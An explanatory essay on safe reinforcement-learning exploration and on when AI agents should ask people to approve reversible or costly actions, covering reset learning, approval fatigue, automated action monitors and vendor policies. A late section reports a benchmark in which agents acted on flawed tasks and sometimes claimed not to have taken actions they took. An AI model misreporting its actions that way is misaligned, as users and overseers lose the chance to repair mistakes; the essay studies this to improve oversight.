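Most learning methods with proven guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption lets an agent try every possible behaviour.

The assumption often takes the form of *ergodicity*, which means that for any two states, some policy will eventually take the agent from the first to the second. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Other researchers call this property "communicating" and use "ergodic" for something stricter. A *trap* is a state or group of states that the agent can enter but not leave. A crashed model helicopter is in a trap because it can't take off again.

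Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't try both, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

Without traps, the question is how long recovery takes. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by the *diameter* of a decision process:

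D = max min E[τ(s′; π, s)].

Here τ(s′; π, s) is the number of steps policy π takes to reach state s′ from state s. The minimum selects the fastest policy for each pair of states, and the maximum selects the pair that is furthest apart.

An agent's *regret* is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned while learning. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret of Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm after T steps is, with high probability, at most about

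D·S·√(A·T),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and "about" leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about √(D·S·A·T). *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents a later algorithm that reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner explain that D matters because a bad action may take an agent to a part of the world from which it needs about D steps to return, and it can lose up to 1 at each step. If D rises from 10 to 1,000, the first bound grows a hundredfold. As long as D is finite, average regret per step still falls towards zero as the agent keeps learning. A trap makes D infinite, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

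An agent may also be unable to tell whether the diameter D is infinite or very large. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares two versions of a process. In the first, the diameter is 1/ε and the best policy earns an average reward of 1 per step. In the second, ε is zero, the diameter is infinite and the best policy earns only 1/2. When ε is tiny, the agent needs a very long time to find out which version it is in. Similarly, a customer could make hundreds of requests before learning that a hotel gives refunds one time in a thousand rather than never.

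Compensable mistakes are hard to represent in this framework because D depends on what the state description includes. If an agent can't earn money and the description includes its bank balance, a single $20 cancellation fee makes D infinite. If the description leaves out the balance, the fee only lowers the reward, which suits a modest fee better. But the designer then has to scale the rewards so that the largest possible fee fits between 0 and 1, and the larger that fee is, the weaker the guarantee becomes in dollars.

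### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most physical systems would break before an agent that assumed ergodicity had explored much. They proposed that the designer choose a *safety level*, δ, and allow only policies that keep the chance of getting home at least that high. The agent leaves its home state and explores until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy such that

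P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

The definition requires a single return policy that works with probability δ across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Having some way back in each world isn't enough, because if the route is on the left in one world and on the right in another, an agent that can't tell which world it is in can't rely on either. Labelling individual states as safe or unsafe also doesn't work, because a risky action that is acceptable once may be too dangerous for an agent that keeps repeating it.

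Checking whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds a good return policy and cautiously estimates its chance of success from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that should reveal the most while keeping the overall estimate above δ. This second step is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which an agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit.

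They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it couldn't leave. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps:

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
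| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the rovers with a safety rule, those that took more risk learned more. But a safety level of 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance of never getting home, which few people would accept for a real rover.

The rule doesn't account for how much a return costs or how long it takes. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a variant that requires the agent to be able to return within a fixed number of steps, which would suit a hotel booking with a cancellation deadline. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that visits only states from which it can safely return to a set of states it already knows to be safe. This is closer to compensation, since the agent can return to any state in the set.

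### Learning to reset

These methods plan with an explicit model of a fairly small world. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), simulated robots learn two policies at the same time. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* then tries to bring the robot and its surroundings back to a starting state.

Before each forward action, the robot estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If this estimate, Q_reset(s, a), is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over, which is called an *early abort*. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset(s, a) estimates the chance that the reset will work. As the reset policy improves, the robot can explore further.

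Early in training, the estimates are poor and the robot may still get stuck. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible if the reset policy fails N times in a row. A person then does a *hard reset*, putting everything back. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a state is irreversible, because the reset policy may not yet have learned a way out. A small N leads to unnecessary hard resets, but a large N leaves a stuck robot learning nothing for longer.

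On a puck-pushing task, a robot with N = 1 needed 64% fewer hard resets than one hard-reset after every attempt. Raising N to 4 cut the number by a further factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the original, but lowered the reward by up to 25%. For a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, raising N brought hard resets close to zero without reducing the reward. In a small gridworld, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, and the agent learned just as quickly.

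Eysenbach and colleagues advise choosing N according to how burdensome a hard reset is. When a repair has a deadline, N must also be small enough to leave a person time to act before it.

In these experiments, a reset counted as successful if the state scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot therefore only had to return to an acceptable state, not an identical one, so many of its resets were compensation rather than undoing. All hard resets also counted as equally bad, whether a robot had pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested giving each type of reset its own penalty.

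*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) weighs the robot time, wear and human attention that each attempt involves when choosing what a real robot should practise next. It reports that no earlier work had weighed all three. Other researchers have reduced the need for people to reset the robot's task by choosing tasks that reset one another, and trained a robotic hand this way for more than 60 hours without a human reset. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses AI models that process both images and text to organise a robot's practice without resets.

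### Estimating reversibility from experience

An agent can also estimate which actions are reversible without learning how to reverse them. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's *degree of reversibility* as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. This is hard to calculate, so they trained a neural network on the easier task of predicting which of two moments from the same run came first. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, which suggests that breaking it is irreversible. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, which suggests that opening it is reversible.

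An agent can be penalized for actions it estimates are hard to reverse, or it can be blocked from taking them and made to choose again. In a small world where walking on grass ruined the grass, an agent using the second method learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on it, though it learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent. But its estimates came from records of another agent that had moved around at random and ruined some grass in the process.

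This kind of estimate can be wrong about compensable actions. An agent with a fixed budget always sees a balance of $100 before a balance of $80, so any action that leads to a fee may look irreversible. The estimates also depend on what agents have tried. If no agent has ever cancelled a booking, booking will look irreversible even if cancellation is free. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this second problem by assuming that the agent's behaviour is varied and changes as it learns.

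Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility by recording how often an agent returns to a state within a set number of steps. They also add a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected. In a gridworld with a cliff, their method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average total reward by 55%. When they removed parts of the method, they found that the rollback was responsible for most of the improvement. However, the rollback works by resetting the agent's position in the simulator's memory, so it cannot recover a physical robot that has fallen off a cliff.

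*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) gives an agent a similar ability in a box-pushing puzzle. After moving back and forth without progress, the agent requests a return to an earlier checkpoint and then solves the puzzle. The checkpoint, like any other, restores only the state that the software controls.

### Asking for help while learning

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent needs information that it can't safely get for itself. Plaut and colleagues add a mentor, and the agent can ask to see what the mentor would do in its current state. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a sufficiently similar state. If not, it asks the mentor. This assumes that an action that is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones.

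They proved that both the number of questions and the regret, measured against the mentor's performance, grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent therefore asks for help less and less often, and its average performance approaches the mentor's. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), had shown only that such an agent could avoid catastrophe, not that it would also do its job well.

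The guarantee is weak when states are complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 534,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

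Their agent learns only from the mentor, so it can't learn from its own non-catastrophic mistakes. They note this omission and give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but non-fatal case of food poisoning. Learning from mistakes could be useful for compensable actions. If a question takes $5 worth of the mentor's time, and an untested hotel booking has a 10% chance of leading to a $40 fee, trying the booking costs less on average, and the agent also learns how the hotel treats cancellations.

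*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that checks whether the agent's current state seems irreversible. Such a check detects a problem only after the agent is stuck, when it needs a repair rather than advice.

### A charge, a cap or a ban

A designer who wants an agent to learn from compensable mistakes can charge it for each repair, cap the total cost of repairs, or ban actions that might need paid repairs. Suppose an agent is learning which hotels suit a company's staff. Over a month it can practise in three ways, and each repair costs $10:

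| Way of practising | Value of what it learns | Repairs | Cost of repairs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $100 | 0 | $0 | $100 |
| Moderate | $160 | 4 | $40 | $120 |
| Bold | $300 | 15 | $150 | $150 |

A ban leaves the agent only cautious practice. A cap of $60 also allows moderate practice, which is worth more than cautious practice. With a charge of $10 per repair and no cap, the agent chooses bold practice.

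The charge works well only if it matches the full cost of a repair. Suppose each cancellation also costs the hotel $3 because it has turned away other guests. At the full cost of $13 per repair, moderate practice is best, with a net value of $108 against $105 for bold practice. An agent charged only the $10 its owner can see will therefore practise too boldly. Above $15 per repair, cautious practice is best. The cap limits the damage from setting the wrong charge, though it may also rule out practice that is worth its cost.

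A cap on average cost is much looser than a cap on every month's cost. Constrained decision processes normally limit the average, and their solutions often choose actions at random. With an average cap of $60, the agent could do best by practising boldly in a random 18% or so of months, spending $150 in each, and moderately in the rest. Moldovan and Abbeel found that such random policies sometimes made their agents wander, so they had the agent take the safest of the actions the policy suggested.

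Charges and caps can also discourage repair. If the agent pays only when it cancels a booking, it can save money by keeping a room nobody needs. A reachability penalty can have the same effect, since cancelling can raise it. If the agent has spent its whole $60 budget, it may be unable to cancel a mistaken booking. It is better to count the expected repair cost when the agent makes the booking. Once the budget runs out, the agent should stop experimenting but still be free to make repairs.

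For exploration, Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend penalizing actions that are unlikely to be reversible. When safety matters most, they recommend banning them. Both methods depend on how likely the agent is to get back to its earlier state, so they could treat an action with a $5 fee to undo it the same as one with a $500 fee. A designer can also combine the methods by banning actions that might lead into a trap and penalizing repairable mistakes, with a cap on those mistakes in case the penalty is too low.

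### What a successful reset leaves out

A robot arm may return to its starting position a thousand times while its gears wear down. In *Leave no Trace*, the cheetah's reset reward depended on its distance from the start, whether it was standing, and a penalty on its movements, none of which would have detected a damaged joint. Similarly, an agent that practises by making and cancelling real bookings leaves an empty calendar each time, but the company has paid the fees and other guests may have gone elsewhere. After enough cancellations, a hotel may refuse the company's bookings.

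People may also do some of the recovery work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot with few manual resets may still depend on a specially prepared workspace, a backup controller or corrections from experts. It recommends that evaluations record this support, including every action blocked before it reaches the robot. Otherwise, a robot might appear to have learned not to drop things when raised edges on its practice table had kept them from falling.

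Even recognising a successful reset can be harder in deployment than in simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues' simulator could compare the current state directly with the starting state, but a real robot has to rely on noisy sensors and may treat an incomplete reset as successful.

Free resets in training can still be useful. *Practice Is Not Free* cites OmniReset, a system that used them to start a simulated robot from many different situations. The resulting policies worked on real robots without further training and were good at trying again after a failure. Free resets are riskier when the task involves fees or other people. If a practice hotel-booking website accepts every cancellation for free, an agent has no reason to learn to book carefully. Its trainers could instead charge realistic fees and make some cancellations fail, at rates based on how real hotels behave.

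## When should a person approve an action that can be compensated?

An agent can prevent some mistakes by asking a person to approve an action before it acts. But answering takes time, and the person may approve the mistake anyway. Whether to ask depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is a mistake;
- d, the chance that the person catches the mistake if the agent asks;
- L, the expected loss from a mistake after any attempt to repair it, calculated as before;
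- a, the cost of asking, including the delay.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p·L. If it asks, it costs a every time, and the mistakes that the person misses still cost p·(1 − d)·L on average. Asking is better when

a + p·(1 − d)·L < p·L,

which simplifies to

p·d·L > a.

Suppose a company's agent is about to book an $800 hotel stay. If the booking is wrong, trying to cancel it takes $50 worth of staff time and works 98% of the time, leaving a $10 fee. If the hotel refuses, the company loses the $800. The expected loss from a wrong booking, L, is 50 + 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 800 = $75.80. If the person catches 80% of mistakes and each question costs $2, the agent should ask for approval when p, the probability that the booking is wrong, is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 75.80), or about 3.3%.

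Now suppose the agent is about to send an email in which a mistake would cause $5,000 of irreparable damage. The threshold is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.05%. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time should therefore book the hotel without asking, but ask before sending the email.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that catching a mistake prevents the whole loss and that the person never refuses a correct action. If the person refuses correct actions with probability f, and each such refusal costs V, the expected cost of asking rises by (1 − p)·f·V. With f at 1% and V at $30, the threshold for the hotel rises from 3.3% to about 3.8%.

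It also assumes that the agent estimates p accurately, although agents tend to be overconfident. An agent that estimates that 1% of its bookings are wrong, when the true figure is 5%, will never ask for approval. Each booking then costs the company about $1 more than if the agent had asked.

L may also leave out losses to outsiders, such as a guest who finds the hotel full because of the booking. The manager who approves the booking can't consent on that guest's behalf.

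Finally, the rule treats each question and each mistake as independent of the others. In practice, people read less carefully as the number of questions grows, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions may make the same mistake many times.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the agent tool calls it studied. How much protection this gives depends on d, and 80% may be far too optimistic a value for d.

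Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*.

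These rates change the thresholds considerably:

| Chance of catching a mistake | Ask about the hotel if p is above | Ask about the email if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed above) | 3.3% | 0.05% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 15.5% | 0.24% |
| 13.6% (average) | 19.4% | 0.29% |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 52.8% | 0.80% |

When the reviewer is tired, asking them to approve the hotel booking is worthwhile only if the booking is more likely to be wrong than right, in which case the agent shouldn't be making it. Asking them to approve the email is still worthwhile even if the email has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

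The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. A traveller may also spot the wrong city more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command. So the figures are only a rough guide to d for a hotel booking.

If the fall from 17% to 5% is due to fatigue, each question also makes later ones less useful. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and then asks about the $5,000 email, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The 12-point fall raises the expected loss from the email by 0.01 × 0.12 × 5,000 = $6, or 12 cents per earlier question. If ten such emails are coming, each earlier question adds $1.20 in expected losses, on top of its original $2 cost.

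Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But it raises the question of whether so many prompts are worth users' time and attention.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits the damage an agent can do. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused 7.

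Asking a person about all 720 actions at $2 each would cost $1,440. If those 7 mistakes were the only ones, a person who caught 80% of them would stop between five and six, so asking would save money only if the average mistake cost more than about $257. A person who caught 13.6% would stop about one, and the average mistake would have to cost more than about $1,500.

People who tire of prompts may also turn them off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

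An automated check can reduce how often an agent needs to ask a person. In Anthropic's experiment, such a check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, however long the session. If a check catches 89% of mistakes and never blocks a correct action, the chance that an action is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.6% once it passes. The agent can then book the hotel without asking, but should still ask about the email unless the reviewer has already answered dozens of prompts. However, a check designed to find dangerous commands could easily miss an ordinary mistake such as a wrong date.

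### One mistake made 500 times

Suppose an agent is booking rooms for 500 employees attending a conference on "03/04". It reads the date as 4 March, but the conference is on 3 April. The agent had estimated a 1% chance of a wrong booking, below the 3.3% threshold, so it didn't ask for approval. By the time anyone checks, the mistake has cost 500 × $75.80 = $37,900.

The threshold for a single booking is misleading here because all 500 bookings depend on the same date, so one $2 question could have covered them all. If the chance of misreading the date is 1%, that question saves about $303 on average. For the whole batch, the agent should ask if the chance of a misreading is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 37,900), which is less than 0.01%. If the bookings instead had separate 1% chances of being wrong, asking about each would cost $1,000 and save the same $303 on average, so the agent would be right not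 to ask.

The repairs may also fail together. If all the rooms are in one hotel, the hotel might accept every cancellation or refuse them all. The average loss is still $37,900, but there is a 2% chance of losing $425,000.

Some ways of reducing approval prompts make repeated mistakes more likely. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If a booking agent worked the same way, a person who chose the second option at the first booking would not be asked to approve the other 499.

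Different actions can also combine to do harm, as in the password leak that Cordon catches by checking the whole task at the end. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that software should judge the planned sequence before the agent takes the first step.

### Budgets, rate limits and later approval

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend rate limits and budget caps for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. A person could also approve the whole plan at the start, or review the bookings at the last point when the agent can still cancel them. For the 500 bookings, these remedies compare as follows:

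| Remedy | Wrong bookings before a person looks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 budget for possible repairs | 13 | $985 |
| A limit of 20 bookings an hour, with a check after three hours | 60 | $4,548 |
| Approval of the whole plan | None | $0 if the person catches the mistake, $37,900 if not |
| Approval just before the cancellation deadline | 500 | $37,900 if the person catches the mistake, $400,000 if not |

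Each unchecked booking has to count against the budget at the full $75.80. If only the expected loss counted, about 76 cents at a 1% chance of error, $1,000 would cover more than 1,300 bookings and the whole batch would go through unchecked. Once a person confirms that the first 13 are right, the agent can have a new budget or permission to finish the batch.

A rate limit helps only if someone is watching. Otherwise, it spreads the same 500 mistakes over 25 hours, during which some cancellation deadlines may pass. The limit should exempt cancellations so it doesn't slow down the repair.

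Approving the whole plan lets the person correct the date before the agent books anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans are probably matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely than individual requests. A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't found out yet, such as the price of the last few rooms. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends combining risky actions into one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined, but leaving out unclear future steps.

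A person asked for approval at the last compensable step has more information, because the rooms, dates and prices are settled. Catching a mistake then reduces its cost from $800 to $75.80. Asking about a single room can therefore save $724.20, and is worthwhile if p is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 724.20), or about 0.35%. When an agent has to buy something non-refundable, it should ask just before the purchase. Systems such as Atomix hold back irreversible effects until the rest of a task has succeeded, which provides a natural moment to ask.

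The agent must ask early enough for the person to reply, and it needs a default in case they don't. If a booked room has a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent should keep it, because the expected loss from keeping it is $8 and cancelling costs at least $60.

In the conference example, having a person approve the plan is the best protection against the agent misreading the date, and a budget would limit the damage if the person missed the mistake.

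### Always ask before irreversible actions?

A simpler rule is to require a person's approval for every irreversible action and let the agent do everything else without asking. Nobody has to estimate p or q, and those estimates matter most when an action can't be undone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding how freely an AI system may act, and considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

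The rule would also produce few prompts. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, an agent would ask about 8 times in every 1,000 calls, and people might read 8 prompts carefully. They could deal with the remaining mistakes by watching the agent and stepping in. Experienced Claude Code users tend to work this way. They let the agent run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. Interrupting an agent can limit the damage from a compensable action, but it can't recall an email that a client has read.

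Irreversible actions can be trivial. Suppose an agent permanently deletes the only copy of last week's lunch menu. If the loss is worth at most $1 and asking a person for approval costs $2, asking is never worthwhile.

Some compensable actions are expensive to repair. Suppose an agent orders a $60,000 machine that the company can return for a 15% fee. A mistake costs $9,000, more than the mistake in the email, so the agent should ask for approval if p is above about 0.03%. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask about the lunch menu but order the machine without approval.

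Ghanem's framework would cover the machine, because it requires approval when an action has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, provided there is time for a proper review. When there isn't, it allows certain actions within limits that a person has set in advance. Huang and Zhou similarly sort actions by both reversibility and impact. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as serious, and a threshold that is too low again produces too many approval prompts.

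A rule that accounts for severity should also account for the recovery window. If the hotel allows free cancellation for only ten minutes and nobody will check the booking by then, the booking is irreversible in practice, even though it is compensable under the hotel's terms. In that case, q is 0, L is the full $800, and the threshold drops from 3.3% to 0.31%.

An agent can combine the two approaches by always asking before irreversible actions, except those a policy lists as trivial, and using p·d·L to decide when to ask before compensable ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a policy tied to specific tools should define which actions are high-impact, rather than a model guessing from the user's wording. Such a policy makes it harder for an agent to justify treating an action as an exception.

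### Do agents stop when they should?

An agent that decides for itself when to ask has to notice when something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one version of each task. The other version contains a single problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right.

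The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. They were no more cautious when a task would change something, refusing or asking in 63% of those flawed tasks and in 62% of the flawed tasks that were only requests for information.

The agents often had the information they needed. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's reply. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 of the benchmark's runs (2.6%), the agent took the action and then claimed that it had not. Such a claim is especially harmful when the action is compensable, because a user who believes the agent has no reason to start the repair before the deadline.

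The models in this test have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also counts stopping as correct in every flawed task, no matter how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could repair it. It therefore measures whether agents notice a reason to stop, but not whether they can tell when a question is worth $2.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame part of the problem on how developers evaluate agents. If a task is missing a necessary detail, an agent that guesses may complete it and score a point, while one that asks may score nothing. They cite a finding that some graders give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

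One proposed safeguard is software that blocks the next tool call when a required detail, check or authorisation is missing. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability was 75% to 92% in the scenarios where the agent had proper authority, so the software also hindered some legitimate work.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

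Anthropic announced in October 2026 that an automated check would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code, the check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

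OpenAI considered both severity and reversibility when it set the policy for Operator, its 2025 web-browsing agent. Buying the wrong shoes was its example of a mistake that would inconvenience the user, and it required safeguards for purchases. Its later *Computer use* guide has three levels:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The final step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning |
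| Ask immediately before acting | Deleting data; sending a message; confirming a payment; unsubscribing from notifications |
| Go ahead if the user's original request allowed it | Renaming or uploading files; sending specific sensitive data |

These levels don't match the distinction between compensable and irreversible actions. The agent must always ask before unsubscribing from notifications, even though the user can usually resubscribe in a few seconds. If the user has approved a specific use of a medical record, the agent can send it for that use without asking again, although nobody can make the recipient forget it. One reason to accept this is that specific approval makes a mistake less likely, which lowers p.

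The guide also requires confirmation for every payment, whatever the amount and even if it is refundable. That is stricter than the p·d·L rule, which would let an agent with a 1% error rate book the $800 hotel without asking.

In a newer version of the guide, written for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells developers to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse, and to limit the number of steps, the time or the cost of a run. A cost limit could work like the repair budget above if it includes the cost of possible repairs as well as ordinary spending.

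Google's computer-use tool includes a safety system that can allow an action, require the user's confirmation or block it. Google also advises against using the tool for tasks in which serious errors can't be corrected. This advice doesn't rule out compensable actions, but the three outcomes don't show the user how difficult or expensive a correction would be.

### What the person should see

OpenAI's guide asks for confirmations that explain the action, its risk and how the agent will carry it out. For a compensable action, the person also needs to know about the repair. A request to approve the hotel booking could include:

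- the action, which is to book a room from 3 to 5 April for $800;
- the repair, which is to cancel on the hotel's website and works about 98% of the time;
- the cost of the repair, about $50 of staff time;
- the deadline, which is 6 p.m. on 27 March, after which the company loses the full $800;
- the residue, which is a $10 fee, a record at the hotel and perhaps another guest who couldn't get the room.

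Writing out the month makes it easier to spot a misread date. The deadline shows how long the person has to check with the traveller. For the 500 rooms, the request should also give the total possible loss of $37,900, not only the $75.80 for each room. If the request said only "reversible", the person would have none of this information and might approve the $60,000 machine without thinking about the $9,000 fee.

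The agent should also state whether the success rate comes from past cancellations or is its own guess, and whether anyone has tested the repair.

Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, because people tend to adopt an answer they have already seen. For the conference, the agent could ask the user to pick the date from a calendar before showing its own interpretation of "03/04".

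Ghanem also suggests planting occasional mistakes to measure how many the reviewer catches. The company could then replace the assumed 80% with its own figure for d. If an agent is known to make mistakes and the reviewer never rejects anything, the reviewer isn't really checking its work.
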